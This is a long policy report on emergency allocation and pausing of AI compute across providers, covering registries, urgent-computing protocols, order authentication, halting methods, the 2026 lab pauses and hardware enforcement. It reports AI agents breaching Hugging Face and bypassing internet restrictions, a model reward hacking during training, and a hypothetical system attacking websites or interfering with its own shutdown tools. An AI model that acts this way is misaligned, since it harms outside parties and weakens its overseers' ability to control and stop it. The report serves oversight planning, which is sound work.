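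India publishes much of the information about compute use that commercial rivals elsewhere would want to hide. IndiaAI's public allocation table, *Number of Our Users*, lists the applicant, the number and type of GPUs, the provider, the subsidy and the length of the project. Users have little reason to object because the government pays part of their bill, and the subsidies listed total about 13.3 billion rupees. A developer paying full price for its own chips would be much less willing to appear in such a table.

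Listing the GPUs has not put most of them to use. In February 2026, Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) reported just over 300 users and 15,114 GPUs in use, out of around 40,000 on offer. A month later, telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) put the share in use at about a fifth. The two may be counting different things, but both attribute the low use at least partly to slow procedures. The idle GPUs could help in an emergency, but a coordinator would have to go through the same procedures to use them.

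Under the portal's rules, IndiaAI automatically approves requests for fewer than 5,000 GPU-hours from users it has already verified. On paper that is enough to run 1,000 GPUs for just under five hours, which could be useful in an emergency. Larger requests go to a committee that takes applications from the 1st to the 25th of each month and publishes its decisions on the 10th of the following month. A team that applied on 25 March would hear on 10 April, but a team that applied a day later would presumably wait until 10 May.

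The committee decides who gets subsidised capacity, but the rules include no way to take it back for a more urgent use. The closest rule is that users lose their approval if they haven't started within 30 days.

China's programme is far larger, and it has the most developed system for identifying computing capacity. The industry ministry's 2025 action plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, calls for each resource to have a unified code covering its owner, industry, location, type and specification. It also calls for providers to open an interface for checking available capacity and to adopt a common interface for using it. Science and Technology Daily's *Plan to Promote Computing Power Connectivity* (2025) describes the aim as making computing power as easy to get as water and electricity.

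The system has one national node, with regional and industry nodes beneath it. The ministry's construction plan, *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, sets out the steps. A provider registers with a regional node, receives its code, has the code filed with the national node, and connects its machines through a standard interface. A customer then submits a request, and the node searches for suitable chips and network routes. The nodes also send monitoring data to the national level.

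By the end of September 2026, the national platform had issued 11.98 million codes and connected 362 exaflops of capacity (an exaflop is a quintillion calculations a second), according to 世界新聞網's *算力互聯網大會武漢開幕 聚焦中國算力產業高速增長* (2026). The codes could represent far fewer physical machines, because virtual machines and software interfaces also receive codes under the action plan. The connected capacity equals about 14% of the 2,592 exaflops of AI computing reported for all of China in the same article, but the true proportion may be lower because the platform also lists ordinary computing.

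A second national system, the China Computing Power Platform, monitors capacity and has a marketplace with more than 200 providers and over 2,000 products, as 每日经济新闻's *全国算力“一张网、一盘棋、一体化”发展格局基本形成* (2026) reports. Both systems can direct new work to available machines, but neither the action plan nor the construction plan mentions a power to remove an existing tenant. The emergency plans and drills that the action plan requires are for keeping the platform itself running.

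China's industry nodes also show how easily a provider can end up running the list. 朱 and 李 (2026), in *国家算力互联互通“1+M+N”行业节点培育名单公布*, report that 245 consortia applied to develop these nodes and 38 succeeded. The winner for the electricity industry, which aims to finish its node in 2027, brings together China Southern Power Grid, State Power Investment Corporation and China Telecom. China Telecom will manage the connected capacity through its own scheduling platform, and the construction plan expects telecoms companies to be among the firms reselling computing. According to 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】工信部：建設國家算力互聯互通節點，構建國家算力體系* (2026), most node operators must hold a telecoms licence, so this overlap between managing and selling capacity is likely at other nodes too. A competing cloud company might reasonably worry about what China Telecom's sales staff could learn.

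The UK has proposed something much more modest. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as MPs examined it in committee in February 2026, would require data centre operators to register with Ofcom, the communications regulator. According to *Clause 13* (2026), TheyWorkForYou's transcript of the debate, operators that meet the bill's threshold would have to give their names, addresses, contact details and directors' names within three months, and report changes within seven days. The opposition spokesman, Ben Spencer, said the clause reflected how little the government currently knows about the sector.

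Neither he nor the minister mentioned chips, spare capacity or tenants. Ofcom would have a useful, reliable list of people to telephone, but it couldn't tell from it whether a building held 50,000 GPUs or a bank's email servers. The seven-day limit is also rather long for an emergency contact. Nothing in the clause, as the two men described it, would let Ofcom move capacity from one user to another.

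### SPRUCE and its right-of-way tokens

Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory and two universities built an emergency interface called SPRUCE (the Special Priority and Urgent Computing Environment) for TeraGrid, a network of US research supercomputers run by independent centres. They designed it for work in which a late answer is useless, such as predicting tornadoes or tracking a gas cloud from a ruptured railway tank. They demonstrated it with a hypothetical weather emergency at a supercomputing conference in 2006, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *new computer software enables rapid response to timecritical emergencies*.

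The system used right-of-way tokens, 16-character codes that an administrator issued in advance to trusted scientists. The administrator set which machines each token covered, the highest priority it allowed, how long a session could last, and when the token expired.

Suppose a warning buoy detects a tsunami. The scientist on duty enters the token's code on a central website, or portal, which starts a session that typically lasts 4 to 24 hours. The scientist lists the colleagues who may take part, unless their names are already attached to the token. They label each job they submit red (critical), orange (high) or yellow (important). Before accepting a job, the supercomputer's software checks with the portal that the token is active and covers that user, machine and level of urgency.

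Users had to have an account at each centre already, and the token only moved them ahead of other users. Each centre decided what happened to the others, and Beckman and colleagues described four possibilities.

| Response to an urgent job | When the urgent job starts | Effect on running jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Put it next in the queue | When enough machines finish their work, possibly hours or days later | None |
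| Suspend running jobs in memory | Almost immediately | Some fail when their network connections time out |
| Save running jobs, then start | Possibly 30 minutes or more on large systems | Can restart from the saved copy |
| Kill running jobs | Almost immediately | Lose unsaved work |

SPRUCE gave users a way to request priority, but when the paper appeared, the centres had not yet agreed to give much of it. All three colours led to the mildest response, so a red job went next in the queue, just like a yellow one. The designers explained that most supercomputers of the time had lost the built-in ability to suspend jobs, and that each centre had its own funders and users to satisfy. The token holders were still test users, so there was no record from real emergencies.

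*Interactive and Urgent HPC* (Reuther, Brown and colleagues, 2024) reports that demand for urgent supercomputing is still growing and that integrating it with normal operations still poses challenges. The centres involved are mostly public and share a scientific mission, so commercial rivals would presumably find it harder.

### Report, reserve, release, confirm

Providers can keep their own software and still share a common interface if each has a translator that turns a standard message into instructions for its own systems. *IRI Compute Job Portability* (Balcas and Yang, 2025) describes how the US Department of Energy's Integrated Research Infrastructure programme plans standard interfaces for the department's laboratories, covering computing, storage and moving data between sites. An emergency scheme for commercial providers could start with four commands.

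*Report* queries a provider for what it could offer. A useful request is specific, such as one for 5,000 Nvidia GPUs in one cluster, within an hour, for three days. The provider replies with a number and a start time, and doesn't need to explain whose work would have to move.

*Reserve* places a temporary hold, in which the provider promises the chips but leaves its tenants' jobs running. This matters when the emergency work needs several providers at once. If A promises 5,000 chips and C refuses, the coordinator can let A's hold lapse and look elsewhere, and no job has been stopped unnecessarily. Holds should therefore expire automatically, perhaps after 15 minutes. Each request also needs a unique number, so that a provider that receives the same request for 5,000 chips twice over a bad connection doesn't set aside 10,000.

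*Release* tells the provider to free the chips and hand them to the emergency team. It should always include an end time, after which the machines return to their usual tenants unless the coordinator renews the order. Without an end time, the tenants could wait indefinitely if the coordinator is busy or cut off.

*Confirm* verifies that the handover has happened. The provider states how many chips it has freed and when. The emergency team then runs a short test job, because its program may not be able to use the chips even if the provider's count is accurate. The provider's statement and the test result both go into a log, which would be useful if a tenant later asked for compensation.

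The provider must also be able to refuse or offer less, giving a reason from a standard list: wrong chips, no capacity, protected tenants, or suspected forgery. The coordinator can respond sensibly to any of these. Getting no reply is much worse, so the scheme would need a time limit after which the coordinator phones the provider.

### Priority and notice

Companies already rank the jobs inside their own clusters using a scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines. Slurm, which is common on supercomputers, lets the administrator choose whether a displaced job stops for good, returns to the queue or is suspended. Kubernetes, which many companies use to run online services, gives each program a numerical priority. If a higher-priority program can't start, Kubernetes removes lower-priority ones, normally allowing them 30 seconds to shut down.

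These rankings don't carry over to another company. A job with priority 1,000 at Provider A may be less important than one with priority 10 at Provider C. Within a single organisation, management can decide which jobs matter most. LLNL, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, publishes an order of importance for unusually large or long runs on its supercomputers, and scientists must justify each such run by its value to the programme. Competing AI companies have no common management, and each would probably consider its own training run important.

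Shared classes might be easier to define by what the provider must do. The top class could require freeing chips within 10 minutes, even if jobs lose work. The next could allow an hour so that jobs can be saved first, and the lowest could require only that the provider hand over machines as they become free. Provider C could not then treat a critical request as next in the queue, as the TeraGrid centres did. A separate protected class would cover work that no draw may interrupt, such as a service hospitals are using. Somebody would have to check which work qualifies, since every tenant would want its own work protected.

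Users of SPRUCE could lose their tokens for misusing them, and a commercial scheme would need a similar penalty. If officials label every request as critical, providers will soon ignore the label.

Notice is the warning a tenant gets before it loses its machines. AWS sells spare capacity at a discount as Spot, and can take the machines back with two minutes' warning. Google's equivalent can give as little as 30 seconds. Beckman and colleagues suggested in 2007 that centres offer cheaper time to users who would let urgent work interrupt theirs, and this part of their design is now an ordinary commercial product.

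Discounted capacity is the obvious place to begin a draw because its users have already agreed to interruptions. Two minutes' notice is enough for software built to expect interruptions, but a big training run could need much longer to save its state. The registry should therefore list the notice that the work on the machines needs, even where the contract allows less.

### Authenticating an order

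A provider has to know that an order to displace paying customers is real. SPRUCE's designers chose a simple code because they feared that complicated security would delay people in an emergency. They copied the US government's priority telephone service, whose users (hospital managers and fire departments, for example) carry a card with a number that puts their calls first when the lines are jammed. A scientist could read the SPRUCE code over the phone to a colleague taking over.

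A thief could use the token just as easily, but the damage would have been limited. The thief would also have needed an account on the supercomputer, and the token covered only certain machines for a certain time. An order to several commercial providers could affect thousands of businesses, so it would need stronger protection.

Digital signatures are the standard way to check that an order is genuine and unaltered. The coordinator signs the exact text of the order with a secret key. The provider checks the signature with a matching public key, which can't be used to make new signatures. If somebody changes 2,000 chips to 20,000 on the way, the check fails. The order must also contain a serial number and an expiry time, or an attacker could record a genuine order and send it again a week later. Large orders could require separate signatures from two officials, so that a single stolen key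 would not be enough.

A valid signature proves only that the key's holder approved the order. The provider still has to check the order against limits agreed beforehand, such as which sites and how many chips it may cover, and for how long. SPRUCE similarly checked each job against the terms of the token.

Signatures would also remove one of SPRUCE's weaknesses. Every urgent job needed a reply from the central portal, so if the portal went down, no urgent work could get through. Beckman and colleagues acknowledged this and said the portal would need backups in other places. A provider can check a signature without connecting to a central server. However, a disconnected provider won't learn that the coordinator has cancelled a stolen key. Short expiry times would limit the harm.

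The channel that carries the orders would still be a very attractive target. An attacker who took it over could disrupt several cloud companies at once, without breaking into any of them, by sending convincing orders to displace their tenants. An attacker could also flood the channel with junk so that the real order arrived late or not at all. SPRUCE's designers listed both impersonation and flooding among the portal's vulnerabilities.

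In some emergencies the attacker might be an AI system, and after the Hugging Face breach it would be unwise to assume that such a system couldn't reach an emergency channel on the public internet. If the coordinator's computers might be compromised, providers need a way to verify orders without relying on those computers.

One reasonable precaution is for each provider to carry out small orders automatically and hold large ones, say those above 5% of a site's chips, until a duty engineer has called the coordinator back on the telephone number in the registry, never one given in the order. The call might not add much delay. The SPRUCE paper has a mock-up of site policies in which a fully automatic centre takes 10 minutes to kill its running jobs and start urgent work, while a centre with a person in the loop takes 15. Those figures were not measured, and a large cloud company might be slower,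 but a five-minute delay seems acceptable to stop a forged order.

### From 200,000 chips to 22,800

An example shows how much the registry fields matter. Providers A, B and C have 200,000 chips between them, and an emergency team's program runs only on A's and C's chips. "Healthy" chips are in working order, and the preemptible share is a percentage of the healthy chips.

| Provider | Chips | Healthy | Preemptible | Usable |
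|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 95% | 20% | 19,000 |
| B | 60,000 | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | 0 (software does not support them) |
| C | 40,000 | 95% | 10% | 3,800 |
| Total | 200,000 | | | 22,800 |

The team can use 22,800 chips, or 11.4% of the total. All of these numbers are invented, and the real ones could be better or worse. If A had overstated its preemptible share and could free only 10%, the total would fall to 13,300. By contrast, repairing every broken chip at A and C would add only 1,200.

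Preparing the software in advance would help much more. If the team had a version that ran on B's chips, and B was 95% healthy and 20% preemptible like A, it would gain another 11,400 chips, increasing its total by half. That is a strong argument for testing emergency programs on several types of chip before an emergency, even though the work is tedious and costs money.

The total can also overstate the capacity available to a single job. A job that needs 20,000 chips in one cluster can't run, because A has only 19,000 available and the other 3,800 are in a different company's building. A task that splits into independent pieces, such as searching thousands of separate programs for security flaws, could use all 22,800.

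The data also has to be moved, and one petabyte (a million gigabytes) takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours, over a connection running at a full 100 gigabits a second. Real connections rarely sustain their full speed. Even if A freed its chips within 30 minutes, the team would spend most of the first day waiting for its files. Beckman and colleagues left data movement for later work, but a 24-hour session under their system would have been almost over by the time a petabyte arrived.

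A terabyte, a thousandth as much, takes 80 seconds at the same speed. An AI model's files might be about that size, so defenders who mainly need to run a model could start quickly almost anywhere. Researchers with a petabyte of medical scans would need a copy stored near the chips before the emergency, or would have to use whichever provider already had one.

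## Pausing workloads that run across several providers

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their AI workloads in the summer of 2026, in most cases for between 11 days and several weeks. These pauses are probably the best evidence of how a halt works in practice, but each company was stopping its own jobs and decided when to restart them. No outside body appears to have paused a developer's work at several providers at once.

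### From the alert to the restart

Suppose a developer is training a new model on 100,000 GPUs at Provider A and using Providers B and C to serve an older model to customers. During training, the new model starts attacking websites, and someone authorized to order a pause does so.

The developer first has to find every machine the new model is using. Much of today's training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which many copies of a model attempt tasks and the training program adjusts the model to favour the attempts that scored well. Each attempt is a form of inference and may also involve running code in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that could belong to another provider. If an order stopped only the training program at Provider A, copies of the model might keep running elsewhere, along with any programs they had already started.

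OpenAI had to pause workloads across several providers after its agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026. It first paused inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). A developer's own scheduler is usually the best place to find such jobs. Providers can check the scheduler's list against their billing accounts, and the coordinator could use a registry to see which providers to ask.

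The next decision, how to stop the jobs, depends largely on how much time there is to save them. A training checkpoint contains the model, a record of recent adjustments to it, and the position reached in the training data. For a model with a trillion parameters, the checkpoint might take up 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 terabytes. Saving it would take 140 seconds at 100 gigabytes a second. Copying it to another provider over a 100-gigabit connection would take about 19 minutes, so a second copy can usually wait until after the halt.

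The latest checkpoint may also contain the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company noticed its Mythos Preview model was learning to win rewards without doing the assigned tasks. The company threw away three days of training and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the behaviour appeared. A developer can only do this if it keeps older checkpoints.

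The operator should switch off automatic restarts before halting anything. Training software commonly treats a stopped job as a failure and restarts it from the last checkpoint, sometimes on different machines. Inference software may likewise launch new copies of a model to replace the missing ones. If one provider stops a job, the job could restart at another provider a few minutes later.

Each provider then confirms which jobs it has stopped and when, and the coordinator compares the replies with the original list. If Provider A reports 98,000 idle GPUs, someone has to find out whether the other 2,000 are broken, running another tenant's work, or still running the model. If a provider doesn't reply, the coordinator may have to ask for a blunter measure, such as cutting the site's network connection.

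During the hold, the developer has to keep the saved files safe and prevent anyone from loading them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company quarantined the weights (the internal numbers that make up a model) of the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. The GPUs could do other work in the meantime, unless investigators need them as evidence or an intruder has tampered with them. That would make a pause much cheaper, but the developer would have to wait for its machines when the pause ended.

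Restarting a paused job needs its own authorisation. OpenAI says it has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. When a job runs across several providers, it would be sensible to restart a small part of it at one provider first, so that there is less to stop if the fault returns.

### Five ways to slow or stop the work

A provider can intervene without switching anything off. The times below are rough estimates for a provider that has prepared in advance.

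| Measure | Time to take effect | Smallest practical target | Effect on unrelated tenants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttling | Seconds to minutes | One job or customer | Usually none |
| Blocking accounts | Minutes | One user or customer | None, unless they share the account |
| Suspending jobs | Seconds, or up to half an hour with saving | One job | Usually none |
| Isolating the network | Seconds to minutes | Part of a cluster | Cuts off anyone on the same part of the network |
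| Cutting power | Seconds to minutes | A row of machines or a building | Stops everyone there and destroys unsaved work |

Throttling slows a workload by limiting the power its chips may use or the number of requests it may handle. It preserves the job's state and is easy to reverse, so it suits an electricity shortage or a suspicion that staff are still checking. It works poorly against an attack in progress, because a workload running at half speed can still break into other systems.

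Blocking an account stops a customer from sending new requests or starting new jobs, but jobs already running may continue. Blocking works well when the danger comes from how people use a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a related case in which a few OpenAI staff had been using a model trained for long tasks, and it failed in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model while it built new tests.

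Suspending jobs comes closest to an ideal pause because it can stop one workload without affecting neighbouring workloads. However, the provider must know which job to suspend, and its control software must be working properly.

Network isolation cuts a workload's outside connections while its chips keep running. In the example, it would stop the attack on the websites before anyone had identified which of Provider A's jobs was responsible. It could also crash a training run that stores its data at another site, and any hospital or bank on the same part of the network would lose its service.

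Cutting power is the bluntest option, and it takes preparation. The operator also has to disconnect the batteries and generators that take over when the mains supply fails. Restarting a large site could take hours or longer, as engineers bring back cooling, storage and networks in order and replace failed parts.

If a system is attacking other companies, it is probably best to isolate it from the network immediately, then suspend its jobs and save their state while it is disconnected. Cutting power makes sense if the provider no longer trusts its own control software. An out-of-control system might interfere with the tools for stopping it, so those tools should run on machines it can't reach.

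### The cost of a sudden stop and the cost of waiting

Customers notice a halt to inference immediately. A business that relies on the model for telephone support, for example, has to find staff to answer the calls. Other providers can take over some of the requests if the order doesn't cover those providers and they have spare chips. Saving the model's state doesn't help these customers, because they need answers during the halt.

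Stopping a training run mainly delays the developer, because nobody else is waiting for the run's next step. The developer loses the work done since the last checkpoint and whatever it could have done during the hold.

The second loss is usually much larger. Suppose the 100,000 GPUs at Provider A save a checkpoint every 30 minutes. A sudden stop can come at any point between two checkpoints, so on average it destroys 15 minutes of work:

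100,000 GPUs × 0.25 hours = 25,000 GPU-hours

If the GPUs then sit idle for 14 days, the loss is:

100,000 GPUs × 14 days × 24 hours = 33.6 million GPU-hours

At an assumed price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, the sudden stop costs $62,500 and the two idle weeks cost $84 million. At $4 per GPU-hour, the idle weeks would cost $134.4 million. The idle weeks cost 1,344 times as much as the sudden stop at any hourly price.

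An official who needs a well-run training job to stop should therefore not wait long for a final checkpoint, since waiting saves at most half an hour of work. Clear conditions for restarting matter far more, because each day they cut from the pause saves 2.4 million GPU-hours, or $6 million at the assumed price.

Going back to an older checkpoint is expensive too. If the run in the example had to discard three days of training, as Anthropic's did, it would lose 7.2 million GPU-hours, worth $18 million. Anthropic has not said how many chips its own run used.

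Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of what a pause could cost a company. In the first half of 2026, it spent about $33 million a day on compute for training, research and internal work. If all of that work stopped for two weeks and the bills stayed the same, Anthropic would pay about $460 million for machines it couldn't use. Its usage-based revenue was about $72 million a day over the same period, so two weeks without inference might cost it around $1 billion in sales, and would also harm its customers. A later section discusses which of these losses anyone else would have to cover.

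These are upper estimates, because a real pause would rarely stop everything. A provider might also be able to rent out some of the idle machines. If it found other users for half the GPUs in the example, the cost of the two idle weeks would fall to $42 million.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

In the 2026 pauses, both companies stopped only particular kinds of work on their newest models. OpenAI's work on customer products continued during its first pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

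| Company | What it stopped | How long | What it required before restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July breach | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation of its research machines and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, after the July breach | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements for that run |
| Anthropic, from late July | Cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Internal ones briefly, external ones longer | Better sandboxes and live monitoring |
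| Anthropic, by August | Higher-risk RL tasks for unreleased models | Several weeks, longer for some | A new automatic monitor, and manual review for some tasks |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference of its most capable models | 11 days by its own count | A repaired network control and further security testing |

OpenAI restarted its workloads gradually after its first pause. It restored a limited, more secure way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed its workloads one by one to decide which could resume. Smaller training runs continued while the largest stayed on hold. The company moved its safety research to the more secure machines first, which makes sense because that research could help it decide whether to restart the rest. When the largest run resumed on 28 August, some smaller experimental runs were still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Path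 to Astra* (2026).

Anthropic stopped evaluations because its own incidents had happened during them. Its models had gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and by 30 July it had halted any such tests that could reach the internet, Axios reports. It restarted them after adding an automatic monitor that can block a suspicious action, end the task and alert a person. Such a monitor can stop one task while thousands of others keep running, which is far more precise than anything a provider could do from outside.

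Anthropic also paused the RL tasks it considered riskiest. By 31 August, it had resumed most of its RL, though some tasks still needed manual review and others needed a newer version of the monitor. In April, it had frozen all changes to its RL tasks for about a month. During the freeze, it found problems in more than 10% of the tasks and restored them only after fixing them.

OpenAI's second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI stopped that run and later paused training of its other most capable models. It decided never to resume training the model involved in the incident.

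Stopping the run took longer than it should have. In August, OpenAI had set a rule that staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that one of its most serious alerts was false. In September, the run did not stop automatically as it was supposed to, which left people unsure whether it should have stopped at all. Someone finally halted it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert, even though OpenAI had full control of the job. OpenAI describes fully automatic shutdown for severe cases as an eventual goal. When an outside order has to reach several providers, a delay of a few hours seems quite likely unless everyone has practised.

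The restart conditions worked better. OpenAI had promised to confirm the repair and to test its defences further before resuming. It used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research systems, and they found previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in how the company had configured its own services. OpenAI fixed these and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. If it had repaired only the original gap, it would have restarted with the other weaknesses still in place.

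The 11 days appear to start on 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the first training run. It announced the wider pause about five days later, so much of the work may have stopped for less than 11 days.

OpenAI also decided for itself that its repairs were good enough. In a separate review, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found several new weaknesses in its internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). An official who had ordered the pause would presumably want an independent check before lifting it.

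Safer operation still requires extra compute after a restart. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI also thinks it will have to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

### Cutting load for the power grid

The risk of power shortages already gives data centres a reason to prepare for outside orders to cut back. Texas Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law, lets the state's grid operator require large new electricity users, generally those of 75 megawatts or more, to reduce their load in an emergency. If the operator ordered a 25% cut, a 300-megawatt site, about the size of Colossus 1, would have to shed 75 megawatts.

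Software can make such a cut without stopping every job. In a 2025 field trial in Phoenix, Arizona, the company Emerald AI reduced the power use of a 256-GPU Nvidia cluster by 25% for three hours. It slowed or paused jobs that could wait and protected the more urgent ones. The trial was very small compared with Colossus 1, which has more than 800 times as many GPUs. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, the reduction would be about 0.09 megawatts.

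An emergency pause could use the same arrangements that electricity grid operators use to signal a site, agree a response time and measure compliance. But a grid operator asks for a cut in power demand without specifying which jobs to stop. A data centre could meet the request by stopping a university's research while a dangerous training run continued. It might also switch to its own generators, which would reduce its demand on the grid without stopping any chips.

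### Hardware that could enforce a halt

The labs' pauses and the grid signals both depend on companies cooperating. Two papers from 2025 cover what governments would need to halt AI work at companies that might not cooperate. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, graded possible measures by how ready the technology was, and described the grades as preliminary. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous.

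They gave their top grade, meaning no technical obstacles, to inspecting data centres, monitoring them continuously, and restricting work on site, for example with switches that turn off chips. Concentrating AI chips in a few registered data centres got the middle grade, meaning it needs significant effort. Controls built into the chips got the lowest grade, meaning not even working prototypes exist.

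Software for monitoring and restricting AI work also got the lowest grade. Barnett and colleagues were concerned with operators who might cheat, and they note that software may be easier to subvert than other methods. Companies stop jobs with software every day, and ordinary scheduling software is probably good enough for a willing provider.

Their paper treats emergencies separately. They think a dangerous system running only in data centres is relatively straightforward to shut down once someone has located it. If it has spread to personal computers, they aren't sure that anyone could stop it. They suggest that cloud companies and other online services check who their customers are, to make it harder for a system to spread this way. They also want circuit breakers in stock markets and power grids to limit the damage a system could do before anyone stopped it.

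The "Compute Pause Button" paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues focuses on preventing very large training runs. Besides the chip registry described earlier, it proposes several ways to build limits into the hardware. This table's estimates of the time needed date from September 2025 and come partly from earlier research.

| Mechanism | How it would work | Research needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
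| Offline licensing | A chip stops or slows sharply after a set number of calculations until it gets a new licence | Within a year, using the chip's built-in software | Skilled users might forge licences or tamper with the software |
| Fixed sets | Only a limited number of chips can communicate at high speed | Under a year | New methods can train across slower connections |
| Model locking | Chips encrypt a model so that it runs only on approved machines | 1 to 5 years | The developer can still misuse the model itself |
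| Tamper-proof calculation caps | A sealed supervising processor counts calculations and halts the chip at a limit | Several years | A developer could split one large run into many small ones |

Offline licensing is the closest thing to a pause button, because an authority could halt chips by refusing to renew their licences, even at a site with no internet connection. As a precedent, Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Intel, which already sells some processors with features that customers can activate later.

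Licensing could be slow to stop chips in an emergency, however. Suppose a chip performs a quadrillion (10¹⁵) calculations a second and its licence covers 6 × 10²⁰ of them. The licence lasts 600,000 seconds, or almost seven days. If the authority stops issuing licences, the average chip will keep running for another three and a half days. Licences lasting an hour would fix this, but then a fault at the authority could stop every licensed chip in the world within an hour, including those serving hospitals.

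Limiting the connections between chips may become less effective as developers learn to train models with less communication. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that Google DeepMind researchers have trained models with about a hundredth of the communication capacity previously needed, without much loss of quality. Improvements in these methods may make it easier to spread a forbidden run over several sites, each of which obeys the limit.

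None of these mechanisms is well suited to pausing one job among many. A chip that has used up its licence stops whatever it is running, and without advance warning, the tenant loses all work since the last checkpoint. The mechanisms make more sense for a long international ban on large training runs, which is the paper's intended use for them.

### Checking that the work has stopped

A provider's confirmation may be mistaken or dishonest, so outsiders need other evidence. Electricity use is the easiest to measure. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, 100,000 busy GPUs would draw about 140 megawatts, and a large, lasting drop measured at the chips' own supply would be hard to fake. The meter has to cover both the site's generators and the grid connection, as the Texas example shows.

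Power readings are much less useful for small workloads. If 2,000 of the GPUs kept running, they would use 2.8 megawatts, or 2% of the original total. An inspector could easily mistake that for cooling equipment or idle machines. Two thousand GPUs would be too few to continue the training run near its old speed, but they could run many copies of a finished model.

Inspectors could visit the site, count the chips and see which are active. Barnett and colleagues suggest pairing inspectors with tamper-resistant cameras for continuous monitoring. Al Ramiah and colleagues would add secure records produced by the chips, which an auditor could use to work out how many calculations went into a model. These records would depend on the sealed supervising processor, so they are probably years away.

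Existing tools would allow a simpler check. At the halt, the developer could give an inspector a digital fingerprint of its checkpoint. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the checkpoint file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. At the restart, the inspector would check that the run was starting from the same file. This would show that the official copy had not advanced during the pause, without the inspector having to see the model.

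Inspecting the original checkpoint file and machines would not reveal a second copy, which a developer determined to continue could load at another provider and train in secret. The check's reliability therefore depends on how complete the list of sites is, and inspectors would need to visit providers that reported having none of the developer's work as well as those that had stopped it.

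## Pausing by contract or by agreement between firms

Ordinary rental contracts already allow compute providers to stop a customer's work. But each contract covers one customer, and the provider usually decides whether to act. Since 2023, researchers have proposed ways for AI companies to pause together, and in 2026 the heads of several companies publicly backed slower development. No company appears to have promised to halt a workload in its data centres when somebody else declares an emergency.

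### What a provider can do under its contracts

Cloud providers' standard terms generally let them suspend a customer who endangers their systems or other people, breaks their acceptable-use rules, or doesn't pay. If the danger is urgent, the provider can usually suspend the customer first and explain afterwards. These terms suit an emergency in which an AI system is attacking outsiders from rented machines, because hacking breaks practically any provider's rules, even if the customer didn't intend it.

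Suspension is much less useful for an emergency draw, because a developer whose training run occupies the chips that epidemic modellers need hasn't misused anything. And if one developer's model became dangerous at Provider A, a suspension clause wouldn't normally let Provider B stop another developer with a similar model.

Ending a contract when the tenant is not at fault usually takes too long for an emergency. Either party can end SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic "upon 90 days' notice", according to SpaceX's stock market filing, as quoted by Willison. Providers can withdraw services sold to the general public faster. In May 2026, xAI gave users less than two weeks' notice that it was withdrawing eight Grok models, and one customer complained of having just paid to switch to one of them.

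A provider can also reclaim capacity, which means taking back machines while the contract continues. Buyers of discounted capacity such as AWS Spot accept this in advance, but developers who pay full price usually do so partly to avoid it. The largest developers negotiate their own contracts, and most of these are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many let the provider reclaim machines in an emergency.

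### The SpaceX–Anthropic lease

SpaceX claims such a right over the machines it leases to Anthropic. On 6 May 2026 the companies announced that Anthropic would take all the capacity of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 GPUs. Anthropic had planned for tenfold annual growth, but in the first quarter its revenue and usage grew at an 80-fold annualized rate, according to Axios. xAI had moved its training to Colossus 2 and had too few Grok users to fill Colossus 1.

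Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote on X that the company would "reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". He had called Anthropic "evil" three months earlier, but now said he had spent time with its senior staff and was impressed.

Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, reported that the formal announcement did not include that condition and that it was unclear whether the contract did. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumed that Musk would decide for himself what counted as harming humanity and called this a new supply chain risk for Anthropic.

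The length of the lease is also disputed. SpaceX stated in a 20 May filing that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) based its headline figure on this schedule. A week later Musk said SpaceX had not committed to such a long lease. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reports that he described a 180-day lease, after which either side could cancel with 90 days' notice. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term because "we might need it back" if compute became scarce.

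The table compares the possible readings, using the full monthly rent throughout.

| Reading of the lease | Earliest end | Rent paid by then |
|---|---|---|
| Either side can give 90 days' notice from the start | 90 days | $3.75 billion |
| The lease ends after the 180 days | 180 days | $7.5 billion |
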